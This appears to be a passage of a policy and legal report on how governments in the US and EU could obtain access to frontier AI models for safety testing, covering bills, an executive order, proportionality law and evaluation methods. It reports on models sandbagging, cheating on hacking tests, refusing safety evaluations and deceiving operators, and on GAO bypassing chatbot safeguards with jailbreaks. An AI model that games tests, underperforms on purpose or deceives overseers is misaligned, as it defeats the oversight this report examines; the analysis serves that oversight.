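CAISI's agreements with AI developers are the closest the US has to regular government testing. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. According to the Congressional Research Service, they let it "receive access to major new models" before and after release. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026) describes the resulting system as a checkpoint in practice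 but not a legal requirement for release.

The Congressional Research Service points out two weaknesses in the 2024 agreements. They did not provide for public transparency about the testing, and they did not cover every frontier company.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, brought the intelligence and security agencies into this arrangement. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to create classified benchmarks (secret standard tests) of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

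- ask whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early, to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the planned release to those other partners, not before the public launch. The order sets this as a maximum, equal to about 21 working days, while the EU's Code of Practice sets a minimum of 20 working days. According to WSGR Data Advisor, earlier drafts reportedly had 90 days.

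The order refers only to "access", without specifying a level, and makes it subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. An account on the developer's API could satisfy that wording, although WSGR Data Advisor writes that the early window gives the government a "pre-release copy" of a model. The agencies may ask for more, and a developer that objects can offer less, but the benchmarks are secret, which makes them awkward to run on a machine the developer controls.

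Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models, so a developer that does not take part breaks no rule. But the disclaimer only prevents officials from using this section as the legal basis for requiring a licence. It does not affect any powers they have under other laws.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers, imposing export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards. According to *License to model* (2026), an account by the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by citizenship, so it disabled the models worldwide. On 26 June the government allowed a limited set of vetted users to access Mythos 5, and on 30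 June it lifted the controls.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that such steps make the framework "voluntary" in name only, and suggests that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. HSF Kramer similarly warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out of the framework.

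That is persuasive as an account of pressure, but the Anthropic case is an odd example of it. Anthropic had already given the government a preview of its model and worked with officials on the risks. This cooperation did not prevent the controls, at least not the first time. Export controls also restrict who may receive a model, so they can stop a sale. An agency could perhaps offer to lift them in exchange for tests, but they do not by themselves oblige a developer to admit testers.

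The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so it is hard to judge how much access it produces. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October that the framework was still secret and that it was unclear even which models it covered. A developer could be deciding whether to volunteer without knowing how competitors had been treated.

Under a separate accord with the White House, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding. An auditor denied access to a company's model would therefore have to rely on its contract or on bad publicity.

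### Weights on request: the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a US Senate bill, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, when asked, provide "materials and information necessary to carry out the program". Under the bill, these may include the system's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and detailed information about its training and design.

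S. 2938 contains the clearest requirement to transfer weights of any of the American texts. It would require developers to "provide to the Secretary" the weights themselves, which in ordinary English means handing over a copy. EU law uses "access to model weights", which leaves open whether the weights must move. A developer could argue that a copy is not "necessary" for the programme because the department could get everything it needs from an inspection on the developer's own machines. The developer would have little else to rely on, since the bill does not require the department to give reasons and contains no procedure for objecting to a request and no rules for storing or destroying what the department receives.

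A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no upper limit. It also could not deploy the system, which would probably cost a large company much more than the fine.

The bill also covers unreleased models. A company becomes a covered developer as soon as it takes steps to start a qualifying training run for commercial use. This wording would leave much less room for the kind of dispute that exists over whether Article 92 covers a model that escapes during testing.

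The department would have to test models with jailbreaks (tricks for defeating a model's safeguards) that match or exceed those expected in the real world, use attackers as skilled as serious criminals or spies, and arrange independent assessments where feasible. Full weights would help with some of this, but not with testing the finished product's filters. The bill doesn't specify which materials each test requires, so an official could ask for all the listed materials before deciding what to test.

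S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 and has not become law. A year later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation.

### Section 5(e) of the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and risk reduction were adequate, and report at least every six months.

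Section 5(e) governs what the IVO may see. It has three short paragraphs, which are easy to misread if taken separately.

The first requires the developer to give the IVO, promptly and on request, "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for its work. "Reasonably necessary" is a lower standard than "strictly necessary", because an assessor can ask for something useful without proving that no other method would do. Grammatically, the phrase might qualify the whole list or only "all other information". If it qualifies only the latter, the IVO could have the records and systems without showing any need for them. The words "all other" suggest that the condition applies to the whole list, and a careful IVO would assume that it does.

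The list in section 5(e) does not include weights, even though the bill defines "model weight" and uses the term in its rules on cybersecurity and incidents. "Systems" probably still includes the model, since it is hard to assess whether safeguards work without trying them. Whether it also covers activations and gradients would depend on what the IVO is assessing. Queries could be enough to check that output filters block bioweapons advice, but an IVO that suspected a model of hiding its abilities would have a decent case for examining its internals.

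The second paragraph lets the developer impose "reasonable security protocols and confidentiality requirements" that are "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". The phrase "narrowly tailored" requires the developer to keep its restrictions narrow. A reader could mistake it for a limit on the request for access, because American lawyers know the phrase chiefly as a limit on what the government may do. The IVO must ask only for what is reasonably necessary.

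Suppose an IVO asks for white-box access to test for sandbagging, and the developer offers a room at its offices where the assessors can read and alter every internal value but can't take any files away. That restriction would very likely count as narrowly tailored, because it protects the trade secret without limiting the tests. If the developer offered only a few hundred API queries, the IVO could fairly call the restriction too broad, because it would protect the same secret by preventing the tests. The bill doesn't define "narrowly tailored", so courts or regulators would have to decide the cases in between.

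Section 4(c) of the bill also requires a wider group of large developers to hire an auditor each year to check that they follow their own frameworks. The bill defines the auditor's access in almost the same words as the IVO's, but the rule is looser because the developer's restrictions on that access need not be narrowly tailored.

| | Annual compliance auditor, s. 4(c) | IVO, s. 5(e) |
|---|---|---|
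| Question | Does the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and protections adequate? |
| What restrictions may protect | Trade secrets, business information, cybersecurity, national security, public safety | Trade secrets and business information |
| Test for restrictions | None stated | Reasonable and narrowly tailored |
| Restrictions named | Limits on notes, copying, keeping or removing materials; review on the premises | None |

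An IVO could use the difference to argue that Congress deliberately left on-premises review out of the developer's options under section 5(e). The developer could reply that "security protocols" naturally include testing on its premises, and it would probably win if the assessors could do their job there. It is harder to explain why the IVO provision omits cybersecurity and national security. A company worried about foreign spies stealing its weights would have to justify its precautions as trade secret protection. That should usually work, but adding cybersecurity and national security to the provision could remove the doubt.

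The third paragraph requires the assessment report to describe any "material limitation" on the IVO's scope, access or information. The report goes to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't remove the passage before officials see it. The developer may redact the public version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and several other interests, but officials can challenge excessive redactions. The provision is sensible and adds little burden. It doesn't guarantee the assessor access, but it makes it difficult to present a test by query as a thorough examination. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office omits both the tailoring rule and the duty to report limitations, so the bill itself is the more reliable source for section 5(e).

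The government would see the results but would not do the testing, since nothing in section 5 gives federal staff the right to run the model. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce a finding or after a serious incident. The department and the attorney general could also request the unredacted report and its "supporting materials".

The IVO must keep "supporting materials" for at least five years. If it had made a copy of the model, someone could argue that the copy was among those materials, and the government could then obtain weights that it had no direct power to demand. Developers would have a strong reason to settle before testing began that no copy would leave their systems.

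A developer that denied access could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, which is probably the more useful remedy because a judge could order the company to give the IVO access. State attorneys general who had opted in could bring the same action. The IVO could refer the matter but not enforce it, and it might hesitate to report a client that pays its fees. The bill counters that incentive by requiring the Commerce Department to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

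Few companies would have to admit an IVO, because the duty applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The auditor requirement starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. A start-up with almost no revenue would be exempt from both requirements, even if it had spent $20 billion on a frontier model.

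Access would also be slow to begin, because the department would have 180 days to write licensing rules and developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to retain an IVO. In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee session on the bill and hoped to add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Trahan has since produced a revised version, which keeps the private assessors but no longer has Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

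### Who should run the tests

In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a separate bill. It would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block some unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) identified the main dispute as who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models, while Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges".

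Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that one idea in the talks was to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would be closer to the EU's information requests than to Article 92, because a developer could answer with its own test results and the secretary would need another power to check them.

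Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Two weeks earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations had urged the Senate to require independent audits. In the same letter, they asked that the government, not the companies, set binding standards, and that states remain free to go further.

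Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, took no part in the negotiations and published her own framework in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, write safety standards, and both the government and outside groups would then test models continuously. A committee aide told Roll Call that biological and nuclear weapons might require national security expertise, while third-party testers might suit questions such as whether AI agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

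That division makes sense because government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons that a private firm shouldn't have, and much of the experience with deceptive models is outside government. But the framework has no legislative text, its penalties are undecided, and it doesn't settle what access either group would get. A bill based on it would need two access provisions, because a specialist testing a model for weapons information and a researcher testing it for deception may need different kinds of access.

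Newer proposals go further. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three bills and the only one with support from both parties, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

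Government staff who test models inside the company don't depend on the developer for fees, and they have less reason to ask for a copy of the weights. But the government has to compete with AI companies to hire enough people who can do the work.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Democrats are due to take control of the next one, which could make Cantwell chair again of the Senate committee that would handle much of this legislation.

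## Necessity, proportionality and the least intrusive means

Laws that let an agency demand access to a model seldom specify how much. They use terms such as "appropriate" or "reasonably necessary" and leave the agency and the developer to dispute how much access that allows. In the EU, courts settle such disputes with the proportionality test, which applies to any EU measure that burdens a person or company. US law has no single equivalent, and for government searches the Supreme Court has rejected a requirement to use the least intrusive means, the part of the EU test that would help a developer most.

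### The steps of the EU test

Proportionality became important in the review of EU measures from 1970 onwards, according to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Principle of Proportionality*. Lawyers usually quote the principle from *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), known as Fedesa, in which the Court of Justice upheld a ban on giving hormones to livestock after the animal-drug industry challenged it. A measure must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate objective, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to that aim. If several appropriate measures are available, "recourse must be had to the least onerous".

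Suppose the Commission suspects a model of sandbagging (underperforming on tests) and demands a copy of the weights to find out. A court would ask four questions, and the demand would fail if the answer to any of them was no.

1. Is the aim legitimate? Protecting the public from a model's hidden dangerous abilities clearly is, and a developer would rarely win on this point.
2. Is the measure suitable, meaning that it can help achieve the aim? Testers with the weights can look for signs of hidden ability, so it probably is. A demand for the weights in order to test customer filters would fail here, because the filters aren't in the weights.
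3. Is it necessary? It isn't if a less burdensome measure would work equally well. Feshti and Golemi describe this step as a choice between instruments that are "equally suitable" for the objective but restrict rights to different degrees. If testers could run the same experiments on the developer's machines, the Commission wouldn't need a copy.
4. Is the burden in proportion to the aim? Even if nothing milder works as well, the court weighs what the tests might reveal against the harm they might do, such as the theft of the copy.

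Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires any limit on a fundamental right to have a basis in law and to respect the essence of that right. A demand for a copy of the weights could fail the first requirement, because it is unclear whether Article 92 of the AI Act authorises such a demand.

A developer would most naturally invoke Article 16 of the Charter, on the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 17, on property, which expressly protects intellectual property. EU courts accept fairly broad limits on both, so the developer would get a proportionality review but probably could not block the demand. Article 7, on private life and communications, and Article 8, on personal data, would matter if access to the developer's servers exposed customers' conversations. A developer that thought the demand too vague to answer could rely on its right to reasons (Article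 41) and its rights of defence (Article 48).

### Meta and the virtual data room

The most useful case on access conditions comes from competition law. In December 2018 a committee of the UK Parliament published internal documents from Facebook, now Meta, about its use of data. The European Commission opened an inquiry and in March 2019 sent the company more than 100 questions. Meta searched for documents using terms it chose, and its outside lawyers then decided which were relevant. Meta handed over "only a handful" when the Commission had expected many more, according to *T-451/20*, a set of lecture slides on the case (Alessi, 2026).

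The Commission responded by choosing the search terms itself. In November 2019 it demanded all of certain employees' documents that contained those terms. After months of talks, it replaced this demand in May 2020 with a narrower one that covered three people instead of 58 and carried a possible penalty of €8 million a day for failing to comply. Some terms were still very broad, such as "for free" and "not good for us". They caught 729,417 documents, which by Meta's account included wills, letters to doctors and details of personal security arrangements.

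The Commission and Meta were both willing to use a virtual data room, a restricted online space where approved people can read documents, but they disagreed about who should control it. The General Court of the European Union's *Order of the President of the General Court* (2020) records that the Commission proposed a data room on the day of its May decision. Meta wanted its own outside lawyers to run the room, and preferred that nobody be allowed in until the main case ended. Bloomberg's *Facebook Wins Temporary Halt to EU Antitrust Data Demands* (2020) cited an unnamed source who said the company had offered a data room and been refused.

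Meta sued in July 2020, and nine days later the court's president temporarily suspended the demand. Meta then handed over all but 83,958 of the documents, about 12% of the total. In October the president set terms for those that had no link to Meta's business and contained sensitive personal data:

- Meta would send them to the Commission separately from the rest.
- As few investigators as possible would read them in the data room, with an equal number of Meta's lawyers present.
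- The lawyers could comment before any document went onto the case file.
- If the two sides still disagreed, Meta could ask a Commission director to decide.

The Commission wrote these terms into an amended decision, which the General Court of the European Union upheld in *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023). The court had never before ruled on a search-term request or a virtual data room, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The action brought by Meta Platforms Ireland (Facebook group) against a Commission* (2023).

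The judgment uses "necessary" in two senses. Competition law lets the Commission request "all necessary information", and information is necessary if the Commission could reasonably suppose that it might help to establish an infringement. The search terms met this low standard even though they caught many irrelevant documents. For the right to privacy, the General Court repeated the Fedesa wording about the least onerous measure, which is stricter as worded. But it concluded that the privacy intrusion was necessary partly because the search terms had met the first standard.

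Meta had argued that its lawyers could pick out the relevant documents and describe the sensitive ones without handing them over. The court considered this but rejected it because the lawyers might leave out documents that the Commission would have wanted, with "no possibility for verification". Meta's suggestion was less intrusive, but it would not have worked as well.

Meta appealed. In February 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the appeals, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026). His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who don't appear to have ruled yet.

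### How far the case helps a developer

A developer that wants the Commission to test a model on the developer's own systems can take some support from this. The Commission was entitled to the documents, but the court's president still controlled who could read them, where and in whose presence. Wolters Kluwer's *Reconciling efficiency and protection of sensitive personal data in EU antitrust proceedings* predicted that the arrangement would inspire a lasting model. The AI Act's implementing regulation already restricts access to the Commission's own papers in a similar way. A company facing a fine may see the unredacted case file only through named outside lawyers and experts, and the Commission can require them to read some or all of it at the Commission's premises. The Commission would find it awkward to call all restricted access unworkable when it has already decided that restricted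 reading is good enough for a company defending itself.

The court's reason for rejecting Meta's alternative also applies to a developer that offers its own test results in place of access. Such a developer is asking to do what Meta's lawyers wanted to do, and should expect to be refused. It has a better offer if it lets the Commission's testers run experiments of their own choosing on machines the developer controls, because the court did not reject that kind of arrangement.

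But the comparison fails on custody, because Meta sent the sensitive documents to the Commission and the data room only restricted which officials could read them. Meta asked for an arrangement that would have kept the documents with its side, but didn't get it. The court therefore did not order the equivalent of keeping weights on the developer's servers.

The data room also served a different purpose, which was to keep irrelevant private papers out of an investigation. Documents that proved relevant went onto the file. Weights can't be sorted in this way, because the model is itself under investigation. Documents also didn't qualify for the room just because they contained business secrets. The disputed documents included commercially sensitive papers on Meta's tax affairs, and the order gave them no special protection. A developer mainly concerned about trade secrets would have to show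 why the officials' ordinary duty of secrecy isn't enough to keep the weights safe. That argument would be about security, which the Meta judgments barely cover.

Reading is also much simpler than testing. An investigator can read an email as well in a data room as in an office, so the room hardly hindered the Commission. A tester needs computing power, tools and freedom to change the model, so a badly equipped room could ruin the work. The rule about lawyers would have to change too, because observers could learn the test questions.

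The General Court reviewed only the search terms that Meta had specifically challenged in its application, and presumed the rest to be valid. If one term had been too vague, the court would have struck out only that term. By the same logic, a court could strike out a decision's demand for weights while upholding its demands for queries and fine-tuning, so a developer should challenge each form of access separately.

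Getting the demand suspended at the start, as Meta did, may matter more to a developer than the final ruling. The judgment came almost three years after Meta sued, by which time a frontier model would be obsolete. To get a suspension, the developer must show an arguable case and a risk of serious, irreparable harm, and the court may also weigh the competing interests. A developer would have strong grounds for suspending an order to hand over a copy of the weights, because no later judgment could guarantee that every copy was deleted, but weak grounds for suspending an order to answer queries.

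### Less intrusive alternatives in US law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, but it does not require the government to choose the least intrusive search. The US Supreme Court confirmed this in *Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a case about police pagers. The city of Ontario, California, paid for a fixed number of characters a month, and Sergeant Jeff Quon kept exceeding the limit. The police chief wanted to know whether the limit was too low for police work. The department obtained two months of messages, removed those Quon had sent off duty, and found that most of the rest were personal.

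An appeals court held the search unreasonable because the chief had a "host of simple ways" to find out, such as warning Quon that the department would audit future messages or letting him black out the private ones. The Supreme Court reversed, calling this approach inconsistent with its precedents. The Alameda County District Attorney's Office lists four earlier cases, from 1985 to 2001, that take the Supreme Court's view. The Court reasoned that a judge looking back can nearly always imagine a less intrusive method, so requiring the least intrusive one would put almost every search in doubt.

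The scope of a search still matters. The Court found this one reasonable partly because it covered only two months and left out off-duty messages. Quon was a public employee using a city pager, with a limited claim to privacy, and an agency that demanded a private company's most valuable file would have more to justify. But a developer couldn't defeat the demand just by pointing to a less intrusive option, as it could try to do in the EU.

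Other parts of US law do compare alternatives. Under strict scrutiny, which courts apply to laws such as those that restrict speech because of its content, the government must show that no less restrictive measure would be as effective. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court kept a law against online pornography on hold because the government had not shown that filtering software would work less well. This test is close to the EU's necessity step. But a developer would have difficulty invoking it, because it would have to persuade a court that a demand for testing burdens its speech, and testing a model doesn't stop anyone from publishing anything.

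In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court applied a middle standard to California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors. The state didn't have to use the least restrictive means, but it did have to show why it needed everybody's names when less intrusive options existed. It lost because it had not shown this. The decision rests on freedom of association, which a developer would struggle to invoke, but it shows that "narrowly tailored" and "least restrictive" are different standards. The FRONTIER Act uses "narrowly tailored" for the developer's security restrictions.

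Judges in civil lawsuits routinely compare alternatives. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires them to limit discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) when a party could get the material from a source that is "more convenient, less burdensome, or less expensive". They can also order that a party reveal a trade secret only in a specified way. The federal court for Northern California publishes a model order for source code. Under that order, reviewers read the code on a secured computer without internet access, can't copy it to their own devices, and may request limited printouts. The company may watch them, but only to prevent copying.

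These rules govern lawsuits and wouldn't automatically bind an agency using a statutory power to test models. But the source-code order is a closer template for hosted testing than the Meta data room, because the file stays with its owner.

| | Meta's data room | US source-code review | Model testing on the developer's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the material | The Commission | The company that owns the code | The developer |
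| What reviewers do | Read and select documents | Read code | Run, probe and perhaps retrain the model |
| Who may watch | An equal number of Meta's lawyers | The company, to prevent copying | A matter for the access terms; watching may reveal the tests |
| What leaves | Relevant documents, onto the case file | Limited printouts | Test results, within agreed limits |

### When is narrower access "equally effective"?

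Where the EU test applies, a developer that offers narrower access wins at the necessity step only if the regulator can answer its question just as well with that access. If the regulator is testing the filters, an offer of queries should defeat a demand for the weights. If it is testing for sandbagging, the developer would have to show that queries don't miss it.

Lawyers on both sides end up arguing about which tests each level of access allows, how reliable the results are and how long the work takes. The argument that white-box access is "excessive" fails if the technical witnesses agree that API queries can't detect the problem.

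The law is less clear about how close in effectiveness a less intrusive test must be to count as "equally" effective. Suppose that query tests would catch a hidden ability 60% of the time and white-box tests 90% of the time. Queries are less effective, so the developer loses at the necessity step. Now suppose that white-box tests would catch it 90% of the time on the developer's machines and 91% of the time on a transferred copy. Read strictly, the hosted tests aren't equally effective either, so the demand for the copy passes the necessity step. It would probably fail at the next step, because one extra detection in a hundred wouldn't justify the risk of losing the weights. Real disputes will rarely have numbers this clear, so a developer should argue both steps.

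In *Meta*, the company had to name a measure that would have been less onerous and still adequate. A developer should likewise propose a specific alternative, stating the operations, computing power and hours it would allow, and provide evidence that tests work under those conditions. The agency then has to explain what testing under those conditions would miss.

### Deference, delay and exaggerated offers

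There is good evidence for the objection that none of this will matter much because judges defer to regulators on technical questions. Alessi calls the General Court's review of Meta's search terms "relatively lenient", and Rantos wrote that the Commission has a margin of discretion in choosing its investigation techniques. Even in Fedesa, the Court said it would overturn a farm-policy measure only if it was manifestly inappropriate.

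But deference has limits. In the *Tetra Laval* merger case (2005), the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion, even when the assessment is complex. The Commission could lose under that standard if it had no evidence on why hosted testing would fail. Objections based on necessity and proportionality can also narrow a request before a case reaches court. Meta used them to get the number of people searched reduced from 58 to three, and the General Court later counted the reduction in the Commission's favour. Judges may also be less deferential at the interim stage. The president doubted the broad search terms, and Noerr's *European Court proposes ad hoc virtual data room in Facebook case* explains that he saw such large requests as similar to dawn raids, which come with stronger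 protections. The full court declined to make that comparison, so a developer can't rely on it heavily.

Delay is a more serious worry. If an agency must try queries first, then fine-tuning, then white-box access, the model may go on sale before the agency gets the access it needs. In the Meta case, 21 months passed between the first demand and the decision that set up the data room. A developer with a launch date could use up the available time by offering slightly too little at each stage, particularly under a scheme like the US voluntary framework, which has a 30-day limit.

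An agency can go straight to white-box access if existing evidence shows that queries would not answer its question, because the test is a comparison of the available measures and doesn't require trying each one in turn. Effectiveness also depends on how long a method takes. If the agency needs an answer in four weeks, a method that takes ten isn't equally effective, even if it is less intrusive. The agency has to be honest about the deadline, since a developer could fairly object to urgency that the agency created by starting late.

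Finally, a developer may exaggerate what its alternative can do. It knows the system better than the agency does and has a strong incentive to call a restricted interface "equivalent to full access". Meta's first document search illustrates the risk of letting a company decide what the regulator needs to see.

An alternative should count as equally effective only if the agency can check that it is. Before accepting a hosted set-up, testers could take an open-weight model, run the same experiment on it through the developer's interface and on their own machines, and compare the results. If the results differ, or if the developer refuses the trial, the agency can explain why the narrower access isn't enough. If they match, the agency will find it hard to justify taking a copy of the weights for that experiment.

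## What query access can and cannot establish

Query access can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, and it lets testers check directly whether a product's safeguards work. It provides much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability or that a rare failure won't happen. A developer therefore has a good case for offering queries instead of deeper access when the agency wants to demonstrate a danger, but a weaker case when it wants to rule one out.

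### What a success proves

In April 2026 AISI tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could hack. One test used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated company network named The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

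The three successes show that the model has the ability, despite the seven failures. Nobody needed to look inside the model to establish this, so an agency with similar results would struggle to argue that it needed the weights to prove the same thing. How far the ability extends is less certain, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

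Testers also have to check how a model succeeded. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in one AISI study tried to get round the rules of its hacking tests, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs. A model that finds the hidden text by a forbidden shortcut has shown some skill, but perhaps not the skill the test was meant to measure.

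### Testing the safeguards on a finished product

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, needed no special access to test four of the most popular chatbots. Its staff covertly prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, all four gave usable information for planning an attack, each in under 12 hours. The safeguards refused requests, removed material or suspended accounts, but GAO got past them with common techniques. It then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

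A copy of the weights would not have been a substitute for the running products. The danger GAO identified was that the chatbots assembled existing information in hours, which could otherwise take weeks or months.

A test that finds no way past the safeguards is less convincing than one that does. According to DIGIT, AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report found that every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way. An agency that finds no bypass should probably suspect that it didn't test hard enough before concluding that the safeguards work.

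### Two government evaluations from July 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of how to report access. Z.ai, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of GLM-5.2, so CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own cloud servers. For comparison, it queried OpenAI and Anthropic models through APIs. On a set of capture-the-flag exercises, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 65.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%.

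CAISI tested the American models with their filters off when measuring hacking ability, and as the public receives them when measuring safeguards. It left refusal training in place throughout, so refusals could still have lowered some of the ability scores.

For the safeguards test, CAISI sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first alone and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. But when CAISI gave it 10 tasks that involved writing working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), it never refused. A tester who tried only the openly malicious requests would have thought the model much safer than it was.

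CAISI had a full copy of GLM-5.2 but only ran it. It didn't retrain the model or remove its refusals, so the test was in effect a query test.

Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 failed to write an exploit that gave an attacker full control in all 41 tasks, while the most capable models succeeded in an average of 20. On The Last Ones, it completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

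These numbers are harder to interpret. The agencies published them before Moonshot's planned release date for the weights and didn't say how they had accessed the model, only that its hosting set-up had limited which tests they ran. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, so the estimate has a wide margin of error. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the access and methods behind it, and a sentence on how the agencies accessed the model and the limits of that access would have helped.

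ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had stopped publishing its research. That may be slightly too strong, since NIST lists a later item on GLM-5.3, a model from August, and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027.

### Four explanations for a low score

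Kimi K3 may have scored zero out of 41 because it can't write such exploits. But a low score can have any of four causes, and testers often can't tell which one applies.

| Cause | What happens | What a tester with queries can try |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't do the task | Set easier or partial tasks to find where it fails |
| Refusal | The model could do the task but declines | Repeat or reword the request; ask for the filters to be off |
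| Weak elicitation | The tester's prompts, tools or budget don't bring out the ability | Improve them until the score stops rising |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately does worse than it can | Look for odd patterns of error and read the written reasoning |

Refusal is usually the easiest to spot because it tends to be explicit. In the tests behind AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got round this by repeating the request a few times. Persistent refusals are a bigger problem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed case of sabotage of safety research by any of four models, but two of the models often refused to take part, and those refusals give little evidence about whether the models would have sabotaged the work.

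**Weak elicitation** is the cause testers can do most about. For some of its published trends, AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what frontier models can do. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt from Z.ai that did little more than set the answer format. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out errors in its own set-up, an easy check that any agency could copy.

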